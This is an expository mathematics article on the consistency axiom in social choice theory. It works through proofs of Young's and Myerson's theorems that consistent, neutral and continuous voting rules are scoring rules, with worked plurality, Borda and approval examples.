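# The consistency axiom in voting theory and the rules it generates

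## What the consistency axiom says

Voting theory, a branch of social choice theory, studies ways of turning many people's ballots into one collective decision. Two members of the French Académie Royale des Sciences shaped the field in the late eighteenth century. In 1770, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that voters rank the candidates, with 0 points for a last place, 1 point for the next place up and so on, and that the candidate with the highest total win. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed instead to elect the candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, point out that Borda's count can fail to elect a candidate who beats all the others, and that Condorcet's principle doesn't determine a winner when no such candidate exists.

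Modern theorists compare voting methods by their axioms, which are general properties that a rule either has or lacks. The most famous result of this approach, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, is discouraging because only a dictatorship meets its conditions when there are three or more alternatives. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) recounts how several authors in the 1970s used the approach constructively, looking for axioms that single out the voting rules people actually use.

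Suppose two groups of voters vote separately under the same rule, and at least one candidate wins in both. Consistency requires that if the groups vote together under that rule, the winners are exactly the candidates who won in both.

### Profiles and choice sets

Three alternatives a, b and c have six strict rankings: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, where abc means a first, b second and c last. A *profile* records how many voters cast each possible ballot, so here it is a list of six whole numbers. If three voters submit abc and two submit bca, the profile is x = (3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0). Pooling two groups of voters means adding their profiles entry by entry. If the second group has profile y = (0, 1, 0, 0, 4, 0), the pooled profile is x + y = (3, 1, 0, 2, 4, 0). Copying every voter n times multiplies the profile by n, so 2x = (6, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0).

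Ballots need not be rankings. Myerson's *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (1995) allows any finite set of possible ballots, including those used in approval voting, where voters mark as many candidates as they like.

A *social choice function* f assigns to every profile x a nonempty set f(x) of winning alternatives, the *choice set*. If f(x) = {a}, then a wins outright; if f(x) = {a, b}, then a and b tie. The function must be defined for electorates of every size so that the choice sets of two groups can be compared with the choice set of their union.

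Most of the theorems combine consistency with three other conditions. One is *anonymity*, which requires that the result not depend on which voter cast which ballot. Merlin shows that anonymity justifies replacing a list of named voters and their ballots with a count of each ballot, because two electorates with the same counts differ only in who cast which ballot. Any rule that takes profiles as its input is therefore anonymous, since profiles record only these counts.

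*Neutrality* means that the names of the alternatives do not affect the result. If three abc ballots and two bca ballots elect a, then swapping a and b on every ballot (three bac, two acb) must elect b. The profile e = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has one voter for each ranking. Relabelling the alternatives only shuffles these six voters, so all three alternatives must tie. A *symmetric* rule is both anonymous and neutral.

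*Continuity* limits the power of small groups. Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, state that if f(x) = {a} and y is any other profile, then f(nx + y) = {a} for all sufficiently large n. For example, under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, let x have two votes for a and one for b, and let y have fifty votes for b. Then nx + y has 2n votes for a and n + 50 for b, so a wins alone once n reaches 51. Myerson's version also covers ties by requiring f(nx + y) to lie inside f(x) for all large n, so a tiny minority can at most break a tie left by the overwhelming majority.

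### The axiom and its two halves

Formally, f is *consistent* if for all profiles x and y,

f(x + y) = f(x) ∩ f(y) whenever f(x) ∩ f(y) is nonempty.

The equation requires every alternative that wins in both groups to win in the union, and every alternative that wins in the union to have won in both groups. A plurality election in two districts illustrates both requirements.

| | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Winners |
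|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 2 | 2 | 0 | a, b |
| Second district | 0 | 2 | 2 | b, c |
| Both together | 2 | 4 | 2 | b |

Since b wins in both districts, b must win in the union. Neither a nor c may win alongside b, because a loses in the second district and c loses in the first.

A rule can meet one requirement and fail the other. The rule that elects every alternative with at least one first place always elects shared winners in the union, because they have a first place in each district. But in the two districts above it elects {a, b} and {b, c}, and then {a, b, c} in the union, where consistency permits only b. The opposite failure occurs under majority rule between a and b if a tied vote elects both alternatives when there are two voters but only a when there are more. Under this rule, when the choice sets of two groups overlap, every winner in the union has won in both groups.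 But two tied pairs of voters each elect {a, b}, while the four voters together elect only a.

Consistency applies only when f(x) ∩ f(y) is nonempty, meaning that the two districts have at least one winner in common. If one district elects only a and the other only c, the axiom places no restriction on the union, which may elect a, c, both, or a third alternative b that won in neither district.

Homogeneity follows in one step. Let y = x. The choice sets f(x) and f(x) certainly overlap, so f(2x) = f(x) ∩ f(x) = f(x), and adding further copies one at a time gives

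f(nx) = f(x) for every positive whole number n.

Under the axiom, only the proportions among ballots count. This excludes some familiar rules, such as a quorum rule that keeps the status quo unless a hundred voters take part. Under that rule, fifty voters who all want a change would fail to get it, but two copies of the same fifty would succeed.

Consistency and neutrality together also imply that adding the same number of voters of each type leaves the outcome unchanged. Every alternative wins in e, the profile with one voter of each type, so f(x + e) = f(x) ∩ f(e) = f(x) for any profile x. Merlin lists this property as a separate condition, independence of symmetric profiles, but every consistent and neutral rule has it.

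### Why scoring rules are consistent

A *scoring rule* fixes how many points each ballot gives to each alternative, and the alternative with the highest total wins. For rankings of three alternatives, plurality voting gives 1, 0 and 0 points to first, second and third place, and Borda's count gives 2, 1 and 0. Approval voting gives 1 point to every alternative the voter marks.

Write s(a, v) for the points that a ballot of type v gives to a, and x(v) for the number of such ballots. The total for a is

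S(a, x) = the sum over all ballot types v of x(v) · s(a, v).

Pooling two groups adds their counts and therefore their totals, so S(a, x + y) = S(a, x) + S(a, y). Let M(x) and M(y) be the highest totals in the two separate elections. No alternative can have more than M(x) + M(y) in the union, and an alternative reaches that bound exactly when it has the highest total in both x and y. Suppose some alternative won both elections. It reaches the bound, so the winners in the union are the alternatives that reach it, and f(x + y) = f(x) ∩ f(y).

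The argument uses the overlap only to show that some alternative attains M(x) + M(y), as any shared winner does. Without a shared winner, every alternative falls short of this bound, and the union's winner depends on how far short each one falls.

The same reasoning covers a *composite scoring rule*, which uses a second set of points to break ties left by the first, a third to break any that remain, and so on. Any shared winner has the highest total on the first set of points in both groups, so the alternatives still in contention in the union are those with the highest total in both. The same argument then applies to these alternatives with the second set of points.

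### Reasons for accepting it

Peyton Young, the mathematician and economist who named the axiom, justified it as an extension of the Pareto principle. Under that principle, if every voter prefers one alternative to another, society should not choose the less preferred one. Consistency applies the same idea to groups, so if separate groups agree on a choice, their union should make the same choice.

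The two conditions are similar in form, but consistency does not imply the Pareto principle, even when combined with *faithfulness*, the requirement that if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins. Together, consistency and faithfulness do imply the narrower result that an alternative wins alone if it is every voter's favourite, as adding the voters one at a time shows. A counterexample to the Pareto principle is the scoring rule for four alternatives that gives 10 points for first place, 0 for second, 9 for third and 0 for fourth. No one would propose this rule, but it is consistent and faithful. If one voter ranks the alternatives a, x, y, b and another ranks them b, x, y, a, then y wins with 18 points, against 10 each for a and b and none for x, although both voters prefer x to y.

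Myerson justifies the axiom by considering two districts that merge. If candidate a wins in both, one may expect a to win in the merged district, without tying with any candidate who lost to a in either original district. A rule without this property can produce what Brams and Fishburn call the multiple-districts paradox, in which a candidate wins every district but loses the election overall.

This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it assumes that a district's choice set is a sufficient summary of its ballots, and a supporter of Condorcet can dispute that. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. If a wins a district only because the rule had to break such a cycle, the merged electorate may contain no cycle, and a majority of it may prefer b to a. The two traditions disagree about whether the district's choice of a should still bind.

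Myerson gives another argument that doesn't involve districts. It concerns a bloc of voters considering a switch from one plan for their ballots to another. A rule is *nonreversing* if such a switch cannot help b against a in one context and a against b in another, where a context is a fixed set of ballots from everyone else. (The exact definition exempts cases in which a and b win together before and after the switch.) Without such a condition, a bloc that is unsure how others will vote can hardly plan. Myerson states without proof that consistency implies nonreversal, and proves that nonreversal implies consistency if all alternatives tie when nobody votes.

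To prove this, suppose that a wins in both x and y, and let b be any winner in x + y. Consider a bloc that switches from casting no ballots to casting x. When the other voters cast y, the switch changes the profile from y, where a wins, to x + y, where b wins. When there are no other voters, it changes the profile from the empty one, where everyone wins, including b, to x, where a wins. So the switch favours b in one context and a in the other. Under nonreversal, this can happen only if a and b both win in all four profiles. Hence b wins in x and in y, and a wins in x + y, as consistency requires.

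### One axiom, several names

The idea appeared several times in quick succession. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, called it separability. Smith's procedures rank all the alternatives, so the condition compares them in pairs. If two groups of voters both rank a at least as high as b, their union must too, and it must rank a strictly higher if either group did. Smith also observed that systems that use points in successive eliminations are not separable. Young's 1974 and 1975 articles called the condition consistency and applied it to choice sets instead of rankings.

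Kit Fine and Ben Fine, also in 1974, worked with a mirror image that they called elimination. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997) define it in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, which surveys more than forty such results. If a does at least as well as b in the pooled profile, and the two tie in one part of it, then a does at least as well as b in the other part. Equivalently, if one group ranks b above a and another ranks them equally, the merged group ranks b above a. Fine and Fine called homogeneity "contraction".

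The name "reinforcement" came later. Myerson credits it to works that Young and Hervé Moulin published in 1988, and it is now at least as common as "consistency". *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024), for example, uses it. Continuity is also called the "Archimedean property", a name that *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) traces to Smith and Young, and "overwhelming majority", which the same paper traces to Myerson.

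The names "consistency" and "reinforcement" can mislead. Where the outcome is a ranking, *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) reserves "consistency" for a condition on each pair of options and "reinforcement" for a much weaker one, which applies only if both groups arrive at the same complete ranking. Economists also call a person's choices consistent when they fit together across menus, so that removing an unchosen dish does not change which dish the person orders. The voting axiom instead keeps the alternatives fixed and varies the voters.

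### What a generator is

A *generator* is a simpler function from which one can compute an entire voting rule. A scoring rule's generator is its table of points, with a row for each ballot type and a column for each alternative. In committee elections, the generator may be a function that chooses candidates for the next seat. *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules* (2023) studies functions of this kind, which take a profile and the members elected so far and return the candidates who may join them.

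It is not obvious that a rule should have a generator of this kind. With three alternatives and 100 voters who submit rankings, there are 96,560,646 possible profiles, and a rule may assign any of seven nonempty choice sets to each. Under neutrality, the choice for one profile fixes the choice for at most five others, which still leaves about 16 million separate choices for this one size of electorate. A neutral scoring rule, by contrast, needs only three numbers, the points for first, second and third place. Brams and Fishburn note that adding a constant to all three, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes who wins. So if a first place is worth more than a last place, the two can be set at 1 and 0, and the value of a second place, t, then determines the winners for any number of voters. Plurality voting is t = 0 and Borda's count is t = 1/2.

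Consistency relates the outcomes at x, y and x + y, and only when the outcomes at x and y overlap. It involves no points or totals. The short proof above shows that scoring rules satisfy it. The converse is much more surprising. Young proved for ranked ballots that every neutral, continuous and consistent rule is a scoring rule, and Myerson proved the same for ballots of any kind.

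## Young's theorem for ranked ballots

Peyton Young proved the theorem for rankings in *Social Choice Scoring Functions* (1975). Each voter strictly ranks m alternatives, so a list of points s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ) has one entry for each rank. A scoring rule is *simple* if it uses one list and *composite* if it uses several. Young's Theorem 1 has two parts.

1. The symmetric and consistent social choice functions are exactly the scoring rules, simple and composite.
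2. The continuous functions among them are exactly the simple scoring rules.

Smith had published a parallel result in 1973 for procedures that rank all the alternatives, and Young gave a shorter proof of it in 1974.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Scoring rules are consistent because point totals add when two groups of voters are combined, and they are symmetric because the points on a ballot depend only on rank. Simple scoring rules are also continuous. Suppose a wins alone in x, at least g points ahead of every rival, and is at most h points behind any rival in y. Then a is at least ng − h points ahead of every rival in nx + y, so it wins alone once n exceeds h/g.

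Proving the converse means deriving the points for each rank from an arbitrary rule that satisfies the axioms. This requires anonymity, neutrality and consistency together. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, gives examples of rules that lack one of them. Plurality voting with unequal weights for the voters is neutral and consistent but not anonymous. Plurality voting with unequal weights for the alternatives, such as counting each first place for a twice, is anonymous and consistent but not neutral. No list of points for ranks reproduces either rule.

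### Negative and fractional voters

The proof turns a question about elections into one about geometry. Profiles with whole numbers of voters are isolated points, and the geometric argument requires subtracting profiles and dividing them by whole numbers. The first step is therefore to extend the rule to negative and fractional numbers of voters.

Consistency and neutrality give f(x + e) = f(x), where e is the profile with one voter for each ranking. We can therefore extend f to profiles with negative entries by adding copies of e until no entry is negative, then applying f to the result. Adding more copies does not change the outcome. With the rankings in the order abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba, a single negative abc ballot is the profile (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Adding e gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has one voter for each of the other five rankings. Under Borda's count, a has 4 points, b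 has 5 and c has 6, so c wins for a negative abc ballot.

Homogeneity extends the rule to fractional numbers of voters. Half a voter for abc and a third of a voter for bca must elect whoever wins when three voters submit abc and two submit bca, because the second profile is six copies of the first. The rule is now defined for every list of six rational numbers, and the extended rule is still consistent and neutral.

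Some authors define their rules directly on fractions of voters. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, point out that such a rule is automatically anonymous and homogeneous, which makes proofs more elegant but comparisons with other results harder. If a rule is instead defined on whole voters, the axioms can be used to extend it to fractions.

The extension has a useful consequence for opposite profiles. All alternatives win in the empty profile 0, since 0 + e = e. If x and −x have a winner in common, then consistency gives

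f(x) ∩ f(−x) = f(x + (−x)) = f(0),

which is the set of all alternatives. So either everyone wins in both x and −x, or the two profiles have no winner in common.

### Where each alternative wins

If a wins, alone or tied, in both profiles x and y, then by consistency it also wins in x + y. By homogeneity, a still wins when x is multiplied by any positive fraction. Because of these two properties, the profiles in which a wins form a *convex cone* over the rational numbers. Any mixture of two such profiles, such as a third of one and two thirds of the other, therefore elects a as well.

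With three alternatives there are three such cones, one for each of a, b and c. Together they cover the whole six-dimensional space, because every profile has a winner, and they overlap where there are ties. Neutrality makes them copies of one another. Plurality voting can be pictured in two dimensions, because only the shares of first places count. The corners of a triangle represent electorates that unanimously put a, b or c first, and every other electorate is placed according to its shares. The winning regions are three equal four-sided pieces that meet at the centre, and each piece contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

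Goto gives a rule that is anonymous and neutral but not consistent. It is plurality voting when the number of voters is odd, but when the number is even it elects every candidate with at least one first place. Suppose a, b and c have 2, 1 and 0 first places in one group of three voters, and 2, 0 and 1 in another. Each group elects a alone, so consistency requires the combined group to elect a alone, but the six voters together elect all three candidates.

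Young proved two lemmas, which Merlin reproduces, to rule out holes in sets that are convex over the rationals. If a set of rational points contains every rational mixture of its members, then it also contains every rational point of its ordinary convex hull, and its closure is an ordinary convex set.

### Only the rank counts matter

A scoring rule depends only on how often each alternative holds each rank. An arbitrary consistent rule might depend on anything else in the ballots, so this is where the theorem's conclusion begins to appear.

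Compare two electorates of six voters. In one, three voters submit abc, two submit bca and one submits cab. In the other, two submit abc, and acb, bac, bca and cba get one voter each. Both have the same rank counts:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second places | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third places | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The claim is that every symmetric and consistent rule elects the same winners in both. To prove it, subtract one profile from the other. The difference is

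z = (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1),

in which every alternative holds every rank zero times on balance. It is enough to show that everyone wins in z, because adding a profile in which everyone wins never changes the outcome.

Some alternative wins in z; call it a. Let z′ be the profile obtained by exchanging b and c on every ballot. By neutrality, a wins in z′ too. The entry for abc in z + z′ is the entry for abc in z plus the entry for acb in z, which is the number of times a comes first in z, and this is zero. Similarly, the entries for bac and bca are the numbers of times a comes second and third. All six entries are zero, so z + z′ is the empty profile. Since a wins in both z and z′, consistency gives f(z) ∩ f(z′) = f(0), the set of all alternatives. So every alternative wins in z.

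The same argument works for any number of alternatives if we replace the single exchange with all the relabellings that leave a unchanged. These take a ranking with a in third place, for example, to every ranking with a in third place, so the sum of the relabelled profiles depends only on how many voters rank a in each position. This step uses the fact that the ballots are rankings.

With three alternatives the reduction is small, from six numbers to five independent ones, but it grows quickly. Four alternatives have 24 rankings and 10 independent rank counts, and five have 120 rankings and 17 independent rank counts. The lost information can include head-to-head results. In the first of the two electorates above, a beats b by four votes to two and ties with c. In the second, a ties with b and beats c by four to two. Every symmetric and consistent rule for choosing winners must still choose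 the same winners in both.

### From rank counts to points

The remaining step is to find points for the ranks. Merlin does this for rules that produce a ranking, where one can check directly whether society puts a above b. A choice set contains less information because it does not order the losers, but symmetry solves this problem.

For any profile x, let x′ be the same profile with a and b exchanged on every ballot. The difference x − x′ isolates the contest between a and b, because c has the same rank counts in x and x′, so its rank counts in x − x′ are all zero. Exchanging a and b turns x − x′ into its opposite, x′ − x. If c wins in x − x′, it therefore also wins in x′ − x, and then everyone wins in both. Everyone also wins in both if a and b both win in x − x′. Otherwise, either a or b wins alone. We say that a is *ahead* of b in x if a wins alone in x − x′, that b is ahead if b wins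 alone, and that they are *level* if everyone wins.

An alternative wins in x exactly when nobody is ahead of it. There are two things to check.

- Suppose b is ahead of a. Then a wins alone in x′ − x. If a also won in x, consistency would make a the only winner in x + (x′ − x) = x′. Exchanging the names back, b would be the only winner in x, which contradicts the assumption that a won there.
- Suppose a and b are level. Then adding x − x′ changes nothing, so x and x′ have the same winners. Since x′ is x with the names exchanged, a and b both win in x or both lose.

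Every profile has some winner w, and by the first point nobody is ahead of w. If nobody is ahead of a either, then a and w are level, and by the second point a wins too.

The rule is now a set of pairwise comparisons, and each one depends only on rank counts. Let d₁ be the number of first places a has minus the number b has, and define d₂ and d₃ likewise for second and third places. These three numbers add up to zero because a and b appear on the same number of ballots. The first two therefore determine the third, and every comparison between a and b can be drawn as a point in a plane, with d₁ on the horizontal axis and d₂ on the vertical. Every rational point occurs, since one abc ballot gives (d₁, d₂, d₃) = (1, −1, 0), one acb ballot gives (1, 0, −1), and combinations of these reach all the others.

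The axioms now restrict how the plane can divide into points where a is ahead, points where b is ahead and points where they are level. If a is ahead at two points, it is also ahead at their sum and at any positive multiple of either. Adding a point where a and b are level does not change the result. Reflecting the points where a is ahead through the origin gives the points where b is ahead, and the two are level at the origin.

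If a is never ahead, everyone always wins, and the rule is the scoring rule that gives every rank the same score. Otherwise the points where a is ahead all lie on or to one side of some line through the origin. This follows from the separation theorem for convex sets, provided that the origin is not a mixture of such points. Myerson has a short argument for the corresponding step in the general theorem. If some mixture of rational points with real weights gave the origin, the weights would solve linear equations with rational coefficients. Such equations have a nonzero solution in nonnegative whole numbers if they have one in nonnegative reals. So the origin would be a sum of points where a is ahead, with repeats allowed. This is impossible, because a is ahead at any such sum and the two are level at the origin.

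Describe the line by three numbers s₁, s₂, s₃, not all equal, so that

s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ ≥ 0

wherever a is ahead. These numbers are the points. The left-hand side is the total score of a minus the total score of b.

We must still show that a is ahead whenever this difference is positive. Suppose the difference is positive at some d where a is not ahead. If b is ahead at d, then a is ahead at −d, where the difference is negative, which is impossible. If a and b are level at d, they are also level at −d. Take any point p where a is ahead and add n copies of −d. Then a is still ahead at p − nd, but the difference there is negative for large n, which is again impossible. So a is ahead at every point strictly on one side of the line, and b is ahead at every point strictly on the other.

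By neutrality, the same line applies to every pair of alternatives, since we can rename a and b as any other two. So one list of points covers the whole rule, and every winner must have the highest total. With m > 3 alternatives the argument is the same, except that d has m entries adding up to zero, the plane becomes a space of m − 1 dimensions, and the line becomes a flat surface of m − 2 dimensions.

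Familiar rules differ only in the direction of the line. This table includes plurality voting, Borda's count and *antiplurality*, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places.

| Rule | Points | The line on which a and b are level |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0) | d₁ = 0 |
| Borda | (2, 1, 0) | 2d₁ + d₂ = 0 |
| Antiplurality | (1, 1, 0) | d₁ + d₂ = 0 |

With three abc ballots, two bca and one cab, the winner depends on the scoring rule. Candidate a has one more first place than b, two fewer second places and one more third place, so the comparison is the point d = (1, −2, 1). This point lies on a's side of the plurality line, on the Borda line, and on b's side of the antiplurality line. Plurality therefore elects a, Borda's count ties a and b with 7 points each, and antiplurality elects b.

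The proof does not assume that voters would rather see their first choice win than their last, so the points need not decrease from first place to last. Merlin notes that authors who want decreasing points add a further condition.

### Ties on the line

The separation argument does not determine the result on the line itself, where a and b have equal totals. If a and b are tied at every rational point of the line, the rule is a simple scoring rule. If a is ahead at some point of the line, then b is ahead at the opposite point, and the same argument applied to the line alone produces a second list of scores, which breaks the ties left by the first.

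With three alternatives, the process must stop after the second list. That list splits the line into two halves on either side of the origin. At the origin, a and b hold every rank equally often, so no further list can break the tie. In general, the space of undecided cases starts with dimension m − 1, and each list reduces it by at least one, so a symmetric and consistent rule for m alternatives never needs more than m − 1 lists.

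For two alternatives, the bound is one. The only possible rules are majority voting, its reverse, and the rule under which both alternatives always win. All three are continuous, so the continuity axiom is redundant here, as Ninjbat (2012) found in *Remarks on Young's theorem*.

For three alternatives it is not. Young's example is plurality voting with ties broken by the number of second places, which has the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Let x consist of one acb ballot and one cba ballot. Then a and c have one first place each, and c wins because it also has a second place. But if a single acb ballot is added to any number of copies of x, a wins because it has one more first place than c.

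| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places in x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second places in x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First places in n copies of x plus one acb ballot | n + 1 | 0 | n |
| Second places in n copies of x plus one acb ballot | 0 | n | n + 1 |

The extra ballot puts *a* ahead on first places, so *a* wins alone for every n, even though x elects *c* alone. In the picture, the comparison between *a* and *c* in x is the point (0, −1, 1), on the vertical line d₁ = 0. With the extra ballot it is (1, −n − 1, n), one unit to the right of the line. Divided by the number of voters, that distance tends to zero as n grows, but it is never zero, so second places never affect the comparison.

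Merlin's example uses a sequence of electorates in which the shares of abc and bca ballots approach equality. Under the same rule, 100 abc ballots and 99 bca ballots elect a, and so do 1,000 and 999. But in the limit, where the shares are equal, the rule elects b, however large the electorate.

A simple rule can imitate this behaviour, but only for electorates up to a certain size. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second 0.01 and a third 0, then in Young's example a has n + 1 points and c has n + 0.01(n + 1). So a wins while n is at most 98, they tie at n = 99, and c wins from n = 100 onwards, as continuity requires. For electorates of at most N voters, a second place worth 1/(N + 1) reproduces the composite rule, since N second places are worth less than one first place. No single value works for every N. The distinction between simple and composite rules therefore exists only because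 the axioms apply to electorates of every size.

Every rule that needs a second list violates continuity in the same way as Young's example. Such a rule has some profile x, of the kind that isolates two alternatives, in which a wins alone although the first list gives a and b equal totals. Let y be another profile of this kind in which b leads on the first list. In nx + y, the copies of x add nothing to the difference between a and b on that list, so b leads by the same amount for every n and wins alone. Continuity would require a to win alone for large n. So if f is continuous, a and b must tie in every profile of this kind where the first list gives them equal totals, and one list is enough. This proves the second part of the theorem.

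Three versions of continuity, of different strengths, are equivalent for symmetric and consistent rules on rankings. Brandl and Brandt note that Myerson's condition, which also restricts how a small group can change a tie, is stronger than Young's, and they use a weaker one themselves. Applied to choice sets, their condition requires only that if nx + y elects a alone for every n, then a is among the winners in x. The three are equivalent because Young's example and every composite rule that needs its second list violate even this condition, while simple scoring rules satisfy the strongest one.

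A composite rule can also be described by a single list of scores if the scores need not be real numbers. Pivato (2013), in *Variable-population voting rules*, proved that, assuming a form of neutrality but not continuity, the consistent rules are the scoring rules whose scores come from a linearly ordered abelian group. The elements of such a group can be added, subtracted and compared, and some may be infinitely small next to others. In Young's example, a first place is worth (1, 0), a second place (0, 1) and a third place (0, 0). The rule adds these pairs entry by entry and elects whoever has the highest total, comparing first entries and then, if those are equal, second entries.

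Whether to require continuity is mostly a matter of taste in tie-breaking. A composite rule can differ from the simple rule given by its first list only when that list produces a tie, and then it selects some of the tied alternatives. The stronger objection to composite rules is that they let a single ballot overturn the choice of any number of identical groups. A supporter can reply that those groups were evenly split on the main criterion, so the extra ballot decided a tie.

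Dropping continuity also makes the theorem more useful in later proofs, because its first part still leaves only a small class of possible rules. Goto uses this part, together with a condition on near-identical alternatives, to single out plurality voting among the symmetric and consistent rules. Since the rule might be composite, Goto applies the condition to every list of points and finds that each one must give the same points to all ranks below the first. The first list that is not constant is then equivalent to plurality's, and later lists cannot separate alternatives with equal numbers of first places because they also depend only on first places.

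### How far a rule fixes its points

Adding a constant to every entry of a list, or multiplying every entry by a positive number, does not change the winners. The lists (2, 1, 0) and (5, 3, 1) describe the same rule, because doubling each entry of the first and adding one gives the second. An alternative that gets S points from n voters under the first list gets 2S + n under the second.

These are the only changes that make no difference to a simple rule. Subtracting the average from each list makes its entries add up to zero. The first list becomes (1, 0, −1) and the second (2, 0, −2), which point in the same direction. If two lists point in different directions after this subtraction, some rational d gives a positive difference under one and a negative difference under the other. In the profile that isolates a and b with these rank differences, one list elects a alone and the other elects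 b alone. For example, suppose two rules both give 1 point for a first place and 0 for a third, but one gives 1/2 for a second place and the other gives 2/5. An alternative with four fewer first places and nine more second places than its rival leads by half a point under the first rule and trails by two fifths of a point under the second.

Young's Theorem 2 concerns uniqueness for composite rules, which allow more freedom in the choice of lists. A later list applies only to alternatives with equal totals on the earlier ones, so adding any multiple of an earlier list to it does not change the result. For example, plurality voting with three alternatives could break ties by second places, by Borda's count, or by the fewest last places, using the lists (0, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) respectively. All three give the same rule, because among alternatives with equally many first places, the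 one with more second places also has the higher Borda total and fewer last places.

We can remove from each list whatever cannot affect the result by shifting its entries so that they add up to zero, then subtracting its projection onto the earlier lists. All three tie-breakers above reduce to (0, 1/2, −1/2), which rewards second places at the expense of third places. If nothing remains, as with a second list that depends only on first places, we can drop the list. The remaining lists are unique up to positive multiples, with one exception that comes from irrational point values.

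Consider the list (√3, √2, 1). Two alternatives have equal totals if

√3·d₁ + √2·d₂ + d₃ = 0.

In a real election d₁, d₂ and d₃ are whole numbers, so the equation holds only if all three are zero. Moving d₃ to the other side and squaring gives 3d₁² + 2d₂² + 2√6·d₁d₂ = d₃². Since √6 is irrational, d₁ or d₂ must be zero, and the original equation then forces the other two to be zero. Two alternatives therefore tie only if they hold every rank equally often. Near ties are common. An alternative with 4 more first places than its rival, 7 fewer second places and 3 more third places leads by about 0.029 points, and one with 13 more first places, 23 fewer second places and 10 more third places trails by about 0.010.

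In the picture, the line for this rule passes through no rational point except the origin, so a second list has nothing to decide. The rule (√3, √2, 1) therefore agrees with the composite rule that follows it with (1, 0, 0) on every profile with whole or fractional numbers of voters, even though (1, 0, 0) points in a different direction and would survive the removal procedure.

The two rules differ only if profiles may contain arbitrary real numbers, as in a model that represents voters as a continuous mass. Such a profile can have rank differences of √2 − 1, 1 − √3 and √3 − √2, or about 0.414, −0.732 and 0.318. These differences lie on the line, so the first list gives a tie, and (1, 0, 0) then breaks it in favour of the alternative with more first places. For rational profiles, a later list counts only if some rational tie remains for it to break. The two ways of counting ties agree when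 the point values are rational, since the line then contains rational points other than the origin.

The symmetric and consistent rules for three alternatives are therefore of three kinds. The first is the single rule under which every alternative always wins. The second consists of the simple rules, one for each direction in the plane of lists that add up to zero, so they form a circle. Those whose points never increase from first place to last fill one sixth of it, an arc with plurality at one end, antiplurality at the other and Borda's count in the middle. The third consists of the composite rules. Each direction whose line contains rational points other than the origin has two of these, which break its ties in opposite ways. For plurality, one favors the tied alternatives with the most second places and the other favors those with the fewest.

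## Myerson's theorem for any kind of ballot

Young's theorem assumes that every voter submits a strict ranking of all the alternatives. Approval voting does not fit this assumption, because two voters with the same ranking may approve different sets of alternatives. Myerson gives an example with two voters who both rank three alternatives in the order abc. One values them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other at 1, 0.9 and 0. Suppose every pair of alternatives is equally likely to be in a race so close that one vote could decide it.

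Both voters should approve a and leave out c. Also approving b can help in a close race between b and c but hurt in a close race between a and b. The voter who values b at 0.1 could gain 0.1 in the first race and lose 0.9 in the second, so this voter should approve only a. The voter who values b at 0.9 could gain 0.9 and lose 0.1, so this voter should approve both a and b. Any rule for ranked ballots must treat the two voters alike, because both rank a first, b second and c third.

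Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, separates rank-scoring rules, where every ballot is a rearrangement of one list of points, from nonrank rules, where voters may choose among several lists. With three alternatives, approval voting has the lists (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so each voter chooses between a plurality ballot and an antiplurality ballot. A theory tied to one type of ballot makes it hard to compare rules that use different types. Ceron and Gonzalez, in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, point out that studies that assume approval ballots from the start cannot formally compare approval voting with Borda's count.

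### The theorem

Myerson assumes nothing about the ballots except that there are finitely many kinds. They could be rankings, sets of approved candidates, grades from 0 to 5 or coloured tokens. A profile x still records the number x(v) of ballots of each kind v, and a scoring rule is a table with an entry s(a, v) for each alternative a and kind of ballot v.

Consistency needs no change. Continuity takes the form that also covers ties, which requires f(nx + y) to be a subset of f(x) for all large n. Neutrality needs rewording because a ballot such as a coloured token does not mention any alternative. It now requires that for every relabelling of the alternatives, some relabelling of the ballots changes the winners in the same way. For rankings or approval ballots, this just means relabelling the alternatives on each ballot.

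Myerson proved that every consistent, continuous and neutral social choice function is a scoring rule. He does not need to assume anonymity separately, because a profile records only how many voters cast each ballot. Ceron and Gonzalez use a similar framework without anonymity, in which a red token may count as support for a when one voter casts it and for b when another does.

Neutrality also simplifies the table. Relabelling the alternatives and ballots turns a table for f into another table for f. The sum of several tables for f is also a table for f, since a winner has the highest total under each table and a loser does not. Adding up all the relabelled versions therefore gives a table that treats the alternatives alike. For ranked ballots, its points depend only on rank, which gives Young's simple scoring rules.

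For approval ballots with three alternatives, the three axioms leave two numbers to choose, p and q. A ballot that approves one alternative gives it p points, and a ballot that approves two gives each q points. Approval voting has p = q = 1. If p = 1 and q = 1/2, each voter divides one point equally among the approved alternatives. Suppose four voters approve only a, two approve only b, and three approve b and c. Approval voting elects b with 5 points, against 4 for a and 3 for c. Under the divided vote, a wins with 4 points, against 3.5 for b and 1.5 for c. The rule with p = q = −1, which elects the least approved alternative, also satisfies all three axioms, so further axioms are needed to single out approval voting.

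*Consistency without neutrality in voting rules* (Zwicker, 2008) showed that the rules generated by tables of points are exactly the *mean proximity rules*. Such a rule gives each kind of ballot and each alternative a fixed location in space, averages the locations of the ballots cast, and elects the alternative nearest to the average.

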